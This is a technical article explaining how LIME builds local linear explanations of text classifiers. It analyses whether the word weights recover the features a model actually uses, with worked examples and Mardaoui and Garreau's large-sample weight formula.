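# Whether local linear explanations recover the features a model actually uses

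## How a local linear explanation of a text prediction is made

A local explanation of a machine learning model accounts for a single prediction. If a classifier labels a film review negative, for instance, the explanation might name "hate" as the word that contributed most to the label. To produce a local linear explanation, software makes many altered copies of the review, records the classifier's output on each copy, and fits a small linear model to those outputs. Each word gets a coefficient in the linear model, and the words with the largest coefficients make up the explanation.

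*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). By December 2024, more than 1,000 articles in the Scopus database had the full name in their title, abstract or keywords, according to *Green LIME* (2025). The method remains popular, as *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes, even though its explanations can change from one run to the next. People who read a LIME explanation tend to assume that the model relies on the heavily weighted words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested this assumption on models whose features they knew, with good results. Whether it holds elsewhere depends on the details of the procedure.

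### Explaining a model through its outputs alone

LIME treats the model as a black box, using only the inputs it submits and the outputs it collects. It therefore ignores the model's parameters, even though a developer often has them. However, someone who does not own the model may have no access to its internals, as Data Imaginist's *Announcing lime* (2017), the post that launched a version of LIME for the programming language R, points out. A method that ignores internals also continues to work on new kinds of model, and lets users compare two models without learning two kinds of explanation.

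Ribeiro and colleagues show that such an explanation can reveal a flaw that a classifier's accuracy does not. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. A classifier that relies on such words will do badly on texts that lack them. This diagnosis is sound only if the classifier actually uses the words LIME lists.

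### The model's features and the words shown to the user

The explanation consists of words even where the model computes with something else. Many text classifiers turn each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that mean nothing individually to a person. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore separate the features that a model computes with from the "interpretable representation" that the user sees. For text, this second representation is a row of zeros and ones, one for each distinct word of the document, recording whether the word is there. The software alters the text, the model converts the altered text into its own features as it would any other text, and the explanation stays in terms of words. (Tables of numbers need an extra step, in which LIME sorts each numerical feature into bins.)

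The separation limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of an image model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". A list of present and absent image patches cannot express what that model is doing. A text model that reacts to the order of two words poses much the same problem. For such models, LIME's software has an option that treats each occurrence of a word as a separate unit, but each unit can still only be present or absent.

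One common set of model features needs explaining here, because the mathematical analysis of LIME for text assumes it. TF-IDF, for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", gives each word a number that grows with how often the word occurs in the document and shrinks with how common it is elsewhere. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, use the version that multiplies m, the number of times the word occurs in the document, by

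v = log((N + 1) / (N_w + 1)) + 1,

where N is the number of documents in the collection and N_w the number that contain the word. In a collection of 999 documents, a word that occurs in all of them has v = 1, while a word that occurs in only nine has v ≈ 5.6. A last step divides all the numbers by a common factor so that their squares add up to 1. As a result, deleting one word from a document changes the numbers of all the words that remain. One thing stays simple: a word's number is above zero exactly when the word is in the document, so a model that reads TF-IDF numbers can still apply a rule about which words are present. In LIME's software the classifier receives plain text, which makes the conversion to TF-IDF part of the black box.

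### A review and a rule

Mardaoui and Garreau also give an example, in which the document is a Yelp review of a restaurant. The review has 35 distinct words in their experiment, but the arithmetic below uses 30. The model outputs 1 if the review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and outputs 0 otherwise. This review contains all three words, so the model outputs 1.

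This model is a useful test of LIME because we can understand it without LIME. Its rule uses only three words, "food", "about" and "everything". Mardaoui and Garreau say that LIME would ideally give these words high positive weights and all other words small weights.

### Making the copies and querying the model

Let d be the number of distinct words in the document. For each altered copy, or perturbed document, the software draws a whole number s between 1 and d, with every value equally likely. It then picks s of the distinct words, with every set of that size equally likely, and deletes every occurrence of them. If "food" appears four times in the review and is picked, all four are deleted. For the sentence "I hate this movie", an April 2016 post titled *LIME* lists "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie" among the possible copies.

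Because the software first draws the number of deletions uniformly, a copy of a 30-word review is as likely to lose one word as 15 or 29, and one copy in 30 is empty. If the software instead tossed a coin for each word, about 19 copies in 20 would keep between 10 and 20 words. The average copy loses about half its words under either method.

The software records each perturbed document as a row of presence indicators, where z_j is 1 if word j is in the document and 0 if the software has deleted it. The original review is a row of ones. The model then receives the text of each perturbed document and returns a number. For an ordinary classifier, this number is the probability of the class that the user asked about, and LIME explains each class separately. The rule about "food" instead returns 0 or 1.

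By default LIME uses 5,000 rows, and the first is the original document. Mardaoui and Garreau treat all 5,000 as random copies in their analysis, but one row in 5,000 hardly affects the fit. Each row requires a call to the model. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but larger models take longer.

Deleting words can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", an example from *LIME-LLM* (2026), and a model trained on natural sentences may behave erratically on such fragments. *LIME-LLM* uses a language model to write fluent variants instead. This problem does not arise with the rule about "food", whose output is well defined for any set of words, so whatever goes wrong there must have another cause.

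### Weighting the copies

A copy that has lost two words resembles the original more than a copy that has lost 28, and LIME makes the first count for more in the fit. It measures the difference by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two rows of numbers. Since the original's row is all ones, the distance of a copy with s deletions works out as

D = 1 − √(1 − s/d).

An exponential kernel then turns the distance into the copy's weight:

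π = exp(−D² / (2ν²)).

The bandwidth ν controls how fast the weight falls as the number of deletions increases. Its default is 0.25 in this notation, which corresponds to a kernel width of 25 in the software because the code multiplies distances by 100. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the kernel as exp(−D²/σ²), which is the same function with σ² = 2ν².

Here are five possible copies of the 30-word review, with the default bandwidth:

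| Words deleted | "food" | "about" | "everything" | Model's output | Distance D | Weight π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

The neighbourhood is wide for a local method. A copy that has lost half its words still gets half the weight of an almost intact one, and copies that have lost more than half their words carry about a sixth of the total weight. The kernel also doesn't account for which words are missing, so deleting "not" moves a copy exactly as far from the original as deleting "the", regardless of the effect on meaning.

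Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose ν, and *Green LIME* says that the sampling, the kernel width and the number of copies are all much discussed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method for dividing a prediction among features makes assumptions, and they class LIME among the methods for which the choice of altered inputs determines what "local" means. Different copies can produce different explanations of the same model, even when each explanation is computed correctly.

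### Fitting the linear model

There remains a weighted ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild pull of the coefficients towards zero. It chooses an intercept β_0 and one coefficient for each distinct word, β_1 to β_d, so as to make the following quantity as small as possible:

Σ_i π_i (y_i − β_0 − β_1 z_i1 − … − β_d z_id)² + λ (β_1² + … + β_d²).

Here y_i is the model's output on copy i, and z_ij is the presence indicator of word j in that copy. The first part sums the linear model's squared errors, with errors on lightly altered copies counting most. The second part is the ridge penalty. The fitted linear model is the local surrogate, and β_j, the word weight of word j, is the amount by which the surrogate's output rises when word j is present and the other indicators are held fixed.

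The software sets λ to 1, but this penalty has little effect because the first part of the expression sums over 5,000 copies, while the second has only one term per word, a few dozen in all. For the 30-word review at the default bandwidth, the penalty shrinks the word weights by at most about a quarter of one per cent. Mardaoui and Garreau therefore set λ to zero in their analysis and use plain weighted least squares. That simplification would need rechecking with only a few dozen copies, or with a document of several thousand distinct words.

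Later variants change almost every part of this procedure. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys them. Some use a model's attention weights to narrow the choice of copies, some replace ridge regression with Bayesian regression to make the results more stable, and some replace the linear model with decision trees. The standard version for text is still the one that Mardaoui and Garreau analysed, and its linear form allows exact formulas for the weights.

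### Choosing which words to show

The regression on the review yields 30 word weights, but the user normally sees fewer. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the explanation to K words, reasoning that nobody can take in hundreds of them. They picked the K words with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitted the weights using only those words.

LIME's current software shows ten words unless the user asks for another number. If the user asks for six or fewer, it builds the list one word at a time. For longer lists, it fits a regression on all the words and keeps those with the largest weights, positive or negative. The software then fits another regression on only the chosen words and shows those weights, which can differ somewhat from the weights in the full regression.

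Mardaoui and Garreau leave this selection out of their theory and study all d weights of the full fit. The omission matters little for the rule about "food". A list of ten words can hold the rule's three words and seven others that the model ignores, so even with the selection, a user would have to use the size of the weights to find the rule.

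## What it means for a model to use a feature

The rule about the restaurant review outputs 1 if the text contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". Deleting "food" from the review leaves the output at 1 because "about" and "everything" remain, and deleting either of those instead leaves it at 1 because "food" remains. It would be odd to conclude that the model uses none of these words, so whether LIME finds the words that a model uses depends on what "uses" means.

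### Five senses of "use"

Let D be the set of distinct words in the document, and f(S) the model's output when only the words in S remain. There are at least five senses in which a model might use a word j:

- Containment: the model's rule, as written down, contains a test of j.
- Dependence: for at least one possible text, adding or removing j alters the output. The words that pass this test make up the model's support.
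- Necessity: removing j alone from this document alters the output, so that f(D without j) ≠ f(D).
- Sufficiency: keeping j, either alone or within a set that has no words to spare, holds the output at f(D) whichever other words go.
- Sampled effect: on at least one of the altered copies that the explainer draws, adding or removing j alters the output.

In the restaurant review, "food", "about" and "everything" all fail the necessity test but pass all the others. "Food" is sufficient alone, and the other two are sufficient as a pair. Adding or removing "food" changes the output on every copy that lacks "about", "everything" or both, which is 69% of LIME's copies of a 30-word review, before weighting. Adding or removing "about" changes the output only on copies that contain "everything" but not "food", which is 17% of them.

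A model can contain a feature without its output depending on that feature. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) gives a formula in which one feature appears twice and never affects the output. Similarly, a rule that fires on "great" with "long", or on "great" without "long", contains "long" but only tests for "great". No black-box explainer can detect which features a model contains, because rules that contain different features can produce identical outputs.

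Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that a model depends on a feature exactly when the feature is necessary for at least one input, or equivalently, when it belongs to a minimal sufficient set for at least one input. For a particular input, though, a feature's necessity and sufficiency can differ. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measures both on eight language models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In one task, the models matched synthetic clients, each with 18 features, to financial advisors and named the three features that had mattered most. The researchers then changed each feature alone to see whether the choice of advisor changed, and kept each feature while masking the other 17 to see whether the choice stayed the same. The two tests' rankings of the named features had correlations between 0.18 and 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order.

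### Four hard cases

| Word in question | Containment | Dependence | Necessity | Sufficiency | Sampled effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awful", where "broken" would do as well | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "refund", on a branch the document never reaches | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| "refund", absent from the document | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| "Los", which always occurs with "Angeles", where the model tests only "Angeles" | no | no | no | no | no |

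Suppose a model flags any review that contains "awful" or "broken", and the review contains both. Only the necessity criterion excludes the two words, because removing either one leaves the review flagged. This matters in practice because removing one word at a time is an obvious way to look for important words. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a greedy method of this kind, which did badly on decision trees. They explain that changing a single feature often has no effect on a tree's prediction. LIME avoids the problem because about half of its altered copies of the review lack "broken", and in those copies "awful" determines the output.

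The second case is a small decision tree that first tests for "excellent" and outputs 1 if the word is present. Otherwise it tests for "refund", and outputs 0 if that word is present and 1 if not. A review that contains both words gets a 1 at the first test, so the tree never tests for "refund". "Excellent" is both necessary and sufficient for this output, and "refund" is neither. But on copies of the review that lack "excellent", the tree reaches the second test and "refund" changes the output. An explanation that lists "refund" therefore correctly describes the model's behaviour on nearby texts but not how the model reached this prediction.

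Counting only the tests on the path that the document takes through the tree does not avoid this problem, because paths often contain tests that the prediction does not need. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva showed this in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020). They trained a tree on the rule "x1 and x2, or x3 and x4". For an input where only x2 is false, the path tests all four features, though x3 and x4 are enough to determine the prediction. In some of the trees they trained on public datasets, paths with unnecessary tests covered up to 98% of possible inputs.

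For a review that contains neither "excellent" nor "refund", the same tree outputs 1 because "refund" is missing. Under Capdevielle and Cifuentes's definition, "refund" is necessary here, because a feature may change to any value and adding the word would turn the output to 0. LIME only deletes words, so it has no presence indicator for "refund". Every copy of this review gets a 1, so the intercept alone fits the outputs perfectly and every word weight is zero.

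In the last case, every text in the data that contains "Los" also contains "Angeles", and the model tests only for "Angeles". Under all five senses of "use", the model does not use "Los", and it does use "Angeles" when a document contains both words. The senses agree only if we can delete one word without the other. On unaltered documents, a test for "Los" would give the same outputs as the test for "Angeles".

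In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict deaths from health survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. An attribution method that changed features independently gave body mass index no credit, but one that accounted for correlations in the data gave it some, because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice of method depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response may prefer to spread credit over correlated genes.

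Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend changing features independently for almost all uses, and that Aas, Jullum and Løland object that this tests the model on inputs that never occur. Methodologists who study the predictor itself seem to favour independent changes for determining what a model uses. For example, *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) defines sufficiency and necessity by how a fixed, trained model behaves when someone sets its inputs.

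The objection about unrealistic inputs still has some force. Hase, Xie and Bansal, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that a neural network's output on texts unlike its training data depends partly on its random starting weights, not just on what it learned. They propose also training the model on texts with missing words, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Someone who can only query a finished model can't do this.

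LIME should therefore find, at best, the part of the support that occurs in the document. Its sampling gives every subset of the document's words some chance of appearing, so with enough copies any such word would show an effect. But with 5,000 copies, LIME could still miss a word that matters only alongside one exact set of fifteen others.

### What recovery could demand

An explanation should at least list the words the model uses and no others. Recall is the share of the used words that the explanation lists, and precision is the share of the listed words that the model uses. A ten-word explanation of the restaurant review that includes all three words the model uses ("food", "about" and "everything") has a recall of 100% and a precision of 30%. Recall alone is easy to inflate, since a list of every word in the document always scores 100%. Ribeiro and colleagues reported recall, which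 was above 90% for LIME, using ten-word explanations of models that used at most ten features for any one input.

A stricter test is whether an explanation ranks the words in the right order, which requires a measure of how much the model uses each word. One candidate is influence, which comes from the mathematics of functions with yes-or-no inputs. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) calls a variable pivotal at an input if flipping it changes the output there, and defines its influence as the probability that it is pivotal at a random input. The 69% for "food" and 17% for "about" are influences under LIME's sampling. If LIME instead tossed a coin to decide whether to keep each word, they would be 75% and 25%. The order is the same here, but the numbers depend on both the model and the sampling.

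An explanation can select features well but rank them badly. In the advisor task, 51% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers left out a feature with a higher necessity score than one they named, compared with 64% of Claude Sonnet 5's. But Pawar and colleagues found that Sonnet 5 ranked its chosen features better, with an average correlation of 0.445, compared with 0.178 for Opus 4.6.

One could also require each word's weight to have the right sign, which is positive if the word's presence raises the output and negative if it lowers it. Some words have no single sign, however. In a sentiment model, "not" may lower the score next to "good" and raise it next to "bad".

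The right size for a weight is the hardest requirement to define. If the model is itself linear in the presence indicators, its own coefficients are the obvious standard. A rule that outputs 0 or 1 has no coefficients, so any "true" size for the weight of "food" depends on how we choose to average the word's effects. Mardaoui and Garreau's ideal for this rule specifies only the set of features and the signs of their weights.

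### Why a good fit is not enough

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the mismatch as

E[(g(X) − f(X))²],

where g is the surrogate, f is the model, and X is drawn from a stated distribution of inputs. The choice of distribution matters a great deal. In an experiment with two-dimensional data, Burger found an average mismatch of 0.054 over whole neighbourhoods and 0.109 close to the inputs under explanation, so the surrogates were worst where a local explanation should be best.

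A surrogate can have high fidelity but leave out a word that the model uses. Suppose a model's score rises by 0.8 if "hate" is present and by 0.02 if "plot" is present. A surrogate that ignores "plot" can have a mean squared error of at most 0.0001 on any set of copies. In the more extreme case of the "Los Angeles" model, a surrogate that contains only "Los" matches the model perfectly on unaltered documents but has a recall of zero.

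Conversely, a surrogate can identify exactly the words a model uses and still fit its output poorly. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if five particular words are all present and, for simplicity, that the software keeps each word with probability 1/2 and weights all copies equally. The best linear surrogate gives each of the five words a weight of 1/16 and every other word a weight of zero. It recovers the set perfectly but accounts for only 16% of the variation in the model's output, because a sum of five small terms approximates an all-or-nothing rule poorly.

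Surrogates with similar fidelity to the model can also have different weights. Burger explained 250 predictions of an income classifier, using several ways of sampling the altered inputs. The weights changed with the sampling method, without comparable changes in how well the surrogates matched the model on fresh inputs.

### Consistency and sufficiency as measures of faithfulness

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures that apply to any kind of explanation. Let e(x) be the explanation of input x, and draw another input x′ from the distribution on which people will use the model. Then

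consistency at x = Pr(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)),

sufficiency at x = Pr(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′).

If the explanation of one image is "contains a zebra" and its label is "savannah", consistency measures how often other images with the same explanation get the same label. Sufficiency measures how often images that contain a zebra get that label, whatever their explanations. Averaging either measure over the images being explained gives a score for the whole system.

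LIME is not perfectly consistent. Dasgupta and colleagues tested it on a model that outputs 1 if two numbers have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The model labels (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) differently, but LIME gave them the same explanation, with a weight of 0.44 for the second number and none for the first. The researchers did not assess LIME's sufficiency, because it is often unclear which other inputs a local linear model applies to.

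Consistency and sufficiency do not measure whether an explanation recovers the features a model uses. An explanation that highlights every word of a review has perfect consistency and sufficiency by definition, even if the model depends on a single word. In an experiment with film reviews and a linear classifier, Dasgupta and colleagues also highlighted only the word with the largest coefficient in each review. These explanations correctly identified the word the model weighted most, but they scored only 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency, because the classifier adds up the weights of many words and one word rarely determines the result. The scores also depend on the population. When the researchers split census records into two groups, the method with the highest consistency in one group did not have the highest in the other.

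### Is there a single right answer?

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, argue that even a trivial model can have more than one correct explanation. Their example scores a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" gets 0.7. An explanation of this prediction in isolation can name only "nice", because that word fixes the score. An explanation that also covers the model's behaviour on nearby inputs can include "good", because without "nice" the score would fall to 0.6 and not to 0.

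Sufficiency can mean that the output stays the same when all the other words are deleted together, or that it stays the same whichever of them are deleted. Another example from Camburu and colleagues shows the difference. A model adds up the scores for each aspect of a beer, with a maximum of 1, and a review mentions an "amazing appearance" (1), a "good smell" (0.6) and a "bad taste" (−0.6). Camburu and colleagues count "amazing" and "appearance" as sufficient because the output is still 1 when every other word is deleted. But deleting only "good" lowers the output to 0.4, so the pair is sufficient only in the first sense.

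This objection has a good answer for the set of words a model uses. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that although one prediction may have many minimal sufficient sets, only one minimal set of features determines the output for every input. This set, the support, contains exactly the features that are necessary for some input. In the film example, the support is "very", "good" and "nice", whichever view one takes of a single review. The proof requires that features can vary freely. If "Los" and "Angeles" always appeared together, either word could replace the other, so the minimal set would not be unique.

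But the support has no order, so the objection still applies to rankings. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the minimal sufficient set is "very" and "good". Shapley values, which average a word's effect over subsets of the other words, rank "nice" above "very". Camburu and colleagues recommend stating which kind of explanation each method is meant to give, and suggest that users may learn more from both kinds than from either alone.

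## The values that the word weights converge to

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same review give slightly different word weights. As the number of copies grows, each weight settles at a fixed value, its large-sample weight. Mardaoui and Garreau proved this for text and derived a formula for these values. With the formula, one can calculate LIME's large-sample weights for a simple rule without running LIME.

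Their proof follows that of *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), which covers tables of numbers. This line of theory began when Garreau and von Luxburg analysed linear models on such tables in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020).

### How many copies the theorem requires

Suppose the model's output never exceeds M in absolute value. For a probability, M = 1. Let β̂ be the list of weights that LIME fits to n copies, and β the list of large-sample weights, which depends on the model, the document and the bandwidth ν. Choose a tolerance ε below M and a failure probability η. The theorem states that the distance between β̂ and β, meaning the square root of the summed squared differences, is below ε with probability at least 1 − η whenever

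n ≥ max{ 2⁹ · 70⁴ · M² · d⁹ · e^(10/ν²), 2⁹ · 70² · M · d⁵ · e^(5/ν²) } · log(8d/η) / ε².

Doubling the number of distinct words, d, multiplies the first expression in the braces by 512. Halving the default bandwidth of 0.25 multiplies it by e^480. For a 30-word review at the default bandwidth, with a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem requires about 6 × 10⁹⁵ altered copies. LIME uses 5,000, and only about a billion different copies of such a review are possible.

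The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for LIME as people run it, but Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments are more encouraging. They ran LIME 100 times on the restaurant rule with 5,000 copies per run, and the weights clustered around the predicted values. With 50 copies the weights varied widely, and with 8,000 they came even closer to the predictions. Using a document with a larger vocabulary made no visible difference, though the paper gives two counts of its distinct words, 52 in the text and 537 in the figure caption. By the usual formula for regression error, a weight in the restaurant example should vary by roughly 0.01 between runs with 5,000 copies each.

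Much of the gap between theory and practice comes from one step of the proof, which bounds how much the regression can amplify sampling error. This step uses the smallest possible kernel weight, that of an empty document, for every copy. At the default bandwidth, that weight is 0.0003, while the average is 0.485. For the 30-word review, the resulting bound on the amplification is about 3 × 10²¹, but the actual figure is about 29. The required sample size grows with the fourth power of the bound, so using the actual figure would reduce the requirement from about 10⁹⁶ copies to about 10¹⁶. That is still far more than needed, so other steps are loose as well.

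Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the dependence on d is too pessimistic, though they could not prove a better one. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) gives a bound for image explanations that grows only with d⁷ and e^(4/ν²). They attribute the improvement to the proof and do not recommend using fewer copies for images.

A narrow bandwidth reduces the information available for the fit, because copies with little weight contribute little. In the text experiments, the word weights were more spread out at ν = 0.05. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found a related problem for a different kind of linear explanation. The number of samples their exact algorithm needs does not depend on how tightly the samples cluster around the input. Their faster, approximate algorithm needs exponentially more samples as the cluster tightens,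 because its guarantee also requires the samples to vary enough to tell the features apart.

### Averages over the copies that keep given words

With the ridge penalty set aside, the large-sample weights are the solution of an ordinary weighted least-squares problem. The solution depends on the sampling only through a few averages, which Mardaoui and Garreau call the α coefficients. For any p distinct words of the document,

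α_p = E[π z_1 z_2 … z_p],

where π is a copy's kernel weight, the z's are the words' presence indicators, and E is the average over LIME's random copies. A copy contributes its kernel weight if all p words survive, and zero otherwise. LIME's sampling and kernel treat all words alike, so α_p is the same for any choice of p words. With p = 0 there is no condition, and α_0 is the average kernel weight.

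The closed form comes from averaging over the number of deletions s, which takes each value from 1 to d with probability 1/d:

α_p = (1/d) Σ_s ψ(s/d) · [(d − s)/d] · [(d − s − 1)/(d − 1)] · … · [(d − s − p + 1)/(d − p + 1)].

Here s runs from 1 to d, and ψ(s/d) is the kernel weight of a copy with s deletions. The product of the p fractions in square brackets is the probability that all p words survive. The first word survives with probability (d − s)/d, the second survives with probability (d − s − 1)/(d − 1) if the first did, and so on.

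At infinite bandwidth every copy has weight 1, so α_p is simply the probability that p given words all survive. The product of fractions equals C(d − s, p)/C(d, p), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerators sum to C(d, p + 1), which gives

α_p = (d − p) / ((p + 1)d).

In a long document this is close to 1/(p + 1). Three given words therefore survive together in about a quarter of the copies, compared with an eighth if the software tossed a coin for each word. For the 30-word review, the values are:

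| | Default bandwidth (0.25) | Infinite bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| α_0 | 0.485 | 1 |
| α_1 | 0.337 | 0.483 |
| α_2 | 0.251 | 0.311 |
| α_3 | 0.195 | 0.225 |

### The formula for a word weight

Least squares requires the surrogate and the model to agree on certain weighted averages. They must have the same average output over all copies, and the same average output over the copies that keep any given word. Written out, with f for the model's output on a copy, these conditions are

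α_0 β_0 + α_1 (β_1 + … + β_d) = E[π f],

α_1 β_0 + α_1 β_j + α_2 Σ_{k≠j} β_k = E[π z_j f], for each word j.

There are d + 1 equations and d + 1 unknowns. In matrix form, β = Σ⁻¹Γ, where the matrix Σ contains the α coefficients and the vector Γ contains the right-hand sides. The proof of the theorem shows that the sample versions of Σ and Γ approach these averages as n grows. Solving the equations gives Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for the weight of word j:

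β_j = (1/c) { σ_1 E[π f] + σ_2 E[π z_j f] + σ_3 Σ_{k≠j} E[π z_k f] },

with

c = (d − 1)α_0α_2 − dα_1² + α_0α_1,

σ_1 = −α_1,

σ_2 = [(d − 2)α_0α_2 − (d − 1)α_1² + α_0α_1] / (α_1 − α_2),

σ_3 = (α_1² − α_0α_2) / (α_1 − α_2).

These constants depend only on the number of distinct words and the bandwidth. For the 30-word review at the default bandwidth, the formula becomes

β_j ≈ −1.20 E[π f] + 11.24 E[π z_j f] − 0.33 Σ_{k≠j} E[π z_k f].

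The first term subtracts the same multiple of the model's average output for every word. The second raises the weight of word j if the model's output is high on the copies that keep it. The third subtracts a small amount for each of the other 29 words, which depends on the model's output on the copies that keep that word.

The third term is necessary because the presence indicators are correlated. If one word survives, this suggests that the copy has lost few words, so the others are more likely to have survived too. In LIME's copies of the 30-word review, before weighting, any other given word survives 48% of the time overall and 64% of the time when "food" survives. Copies with "food" get a high output. Words that the model ignores appear more often in those copies, so the regression has to remove this shared effect.

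Comparing two words gives a simpler result. Subtracting the equation for word k from the equation for word j cancels everything that they have in common:

β_j − β_k = (E[π z_j f] − E[π z_k f]) / (α_1 − α_2).

Since α_1 is larger than α_2, the word with the larger E[π z_j f] gets the larger weight, so in the limit LIME ranks words by the model's weighted average output on the copies that keep them. This holds for any bounded model, including a neural network. But computing the averages exactly for an arbitrary model requires querying it on every subset of the words, about a billion subsets for this review, so exact results are practical only for models with a simple structure.

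### A constant model and a single-word test

If a model outputs 1 for every text, no word should get any weight. A surrogate with an intercept of 1 and zero word weights reproduces the output perfectly, so it must be the unique least-squares solution. The formula also gives zero weights, because with f = 1, E[π f] is α_0 and E[π z_j f] is α_1 for every word, and the three terms sum to zero.

Now suppose the model outputs 1 if the document contains "food" and 0 otherwise. For "food", E[π z_j f] is α_1, because z_j and f are both 1 whenever "food" survives. For any other word it is α_2, because that word and "food" must both survive. The difference between their weights is (α_1 − α_2)/(α_1 − α_2) = 1. The full solution gives "food" a weight of exactly 1 and every other word exactly 0, at any bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau print "p = 0" for this case, where p is the number of words the rule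 tests, but it should be p = 1, because p = 0 gives the constant model.

Both checks work because the surrogate can copy the model exactly. It can also exactly copy any model that adds a fixed amount for each word present, so LIME recovers all of that model's coefficients.

### Explaining a sum of models

The model's output enters the formula only through averages, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Therefore, for any two models f and g,

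β^(f+g) = β^f + β^g,

where the superscript names the model that LIME explains. Multiplying a model's output by a constant also multiplies its weights by that constant.

The weights are linear in the model, which makes larger models easier to analyse. The weights for a random forest that averages 1,000 trees are the average of the individual trees' weights. Mardaoui and Garreau checked this linearity on two random forests and found that it held, apart from sampling noise. One can also write the rule about "food" as a sum of simpler rules, find the weights for each, and add them up.

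A classifier's class probabilities always sum to 1, so by linearity, a word's weights for the different classes sum to its weight for a constant model, which is zero. With two classes, the word weights for "negative" are those for "positive" with the signs reversed, so the second explanation adds no information.

Linearity applies only to the number that LIME explains. If a forest outputs the majority vote of its trees instead of their average, its weights need not be the average of the trees' weights. A logistic regression adds up a score for each word and then converts the total into a probability. LIME normally explains the probability, so the weights for the separate scores do not simply add up to the weights for the probability.

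Many other explanation methods are also linear in the model. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes LIME, Shapley values and the removal of one feature at a time as different linear combinations of the model's outputs on subsets of the features.

### The formula at infinite bandwidth

The formula is easiest to interpret when every copy has the same weight. Up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/d, it becomes

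β_j ≈ 3 E[f | word j present] − (3/d) Σ_k E[f | word k present],

where E[f | word j present] is the model's average output on copies that keep word j. A word gets a large positive weight if this average is well above the typical average for the document's words. The main text of Mardaoui and Garreau's paper leaves out the factor of 3, but the supplement includes it.

The single-word test shows why the factor is 3. The average output is 1 on copies that keep "food" and about 2/3 on copies that keep some other word, because "food" remains in about two-thirds of those copies. The difference is 1/3, so the factor must be 3 to give "food" a weight of 1. For the 30-word review, the approximation gives "food" a weight of 1.03 and every other word −0.04, close to the exact values of 1 and 0.

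For images, LIME keeps each patch with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Garreau and Mardaoui show that with this sampling, a patch's weight at infinite bandwidth is twice the difference between the average output with the patch present and the average output overall.

The simplified formula can also be useful at the default bandwidth. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) used it in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* to approximate LIME's weights for a small neural network with an attention mechanism, which determines how much each word contributes to the output. On a negative review with 71 distinct words, the approximation closely matched five runs of LIME with default settings. However, the formula is not reliable for every word. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the weight of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Sampling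 more copies would not resolve this conflict, because the weights converge to different values at different bandwidths.

### What the formula assumes

The formula describes the fit on all the words, not the refit on the few that LIME shows. Suppose a model adds 1 for "great" and 1 for "fun", and a user asks LIME to show one word. In the full fit, both words have a weight of 1. If LIME keeps "great", the refit gives it a weight of about 1.16 in a 30-word review at the default bandwidth, because copies that keep "great" also tend to keep "fun". Selection also means that the weights are no longer linear in the model, since LIME may choose different words for two models than for their sum.

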